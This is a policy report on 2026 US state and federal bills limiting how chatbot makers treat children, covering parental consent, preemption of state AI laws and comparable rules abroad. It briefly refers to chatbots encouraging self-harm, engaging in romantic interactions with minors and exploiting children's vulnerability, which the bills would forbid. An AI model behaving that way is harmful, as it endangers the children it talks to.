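California's legislature passed more bills limiting how chatbot makers can treat children, and Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026). Anyone who would have to comply with those bills or New York's S 9051 should check the state's official records to see whether they became law, because news reports often call a bill a law as soon as legislators pass it.

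Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from a consumer group that promotes its own model bill, lists 12 state bills with limits that a parent's consent could override. By 23 June 2026, 11 had failed and one had been withdrawn. This is weak evidence that legislators dislike parental consent, since most of the tracker's other bills also failed.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June, although key senators already opposed it, as Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported. The Senate's competing version dates from 5 August, according to Campbell (2026) in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a committee advanced four proposals that day, on addictive design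 and chatbots among other things, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". Civil liberties groups also object to the package, but for a different reason. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026) argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it is an attempt to control people's browsing and private messages.

Two newer Senate bills take a middle position. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, combines duties on chatbot companies with "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Jon Husted and Andy Kim's bill would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children.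 The bill replaces an earlier version that would have barred minors from using companion chatbots unless a parent registered the account. None of these federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that hasn't when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

Other governments leave parents less choice. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, and parents can't consent on a child's behalf. The law doesn't cover ChatGPT, but it should keep younger teenagers away from assistants built into those platforms, such as Snapchat's My AI. In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that exploit children's vulnerability in seriously harmful ways. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers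 to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, which left it unclear whether private one-to-one companions are covered.

### Whether Washington will override the states

The White House has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months later. JCOTS thinks the exception is one reason several states focused on minors.

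Only Congress could settle the matter permanently, and there have been several attempts. In June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws, including age verification, in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan House draft that month would have overridden state laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

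The effect on families would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress required every company to offer a strong default teen mode, Tom would benefit even in a state that has passed no law of its own. If it required only disclosures and parental tools and overrode stricter state rules, a child in California whose parents don't use the tools could have less protection than now.

Technology companies are trying to influence the outcome at both levels of government. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they have tried to write state rules to exempt some of their key products. Parents may support a chatbot law without realising that it leaves out the assistant their child uses, so the exemptions are worth reading first.

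Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.
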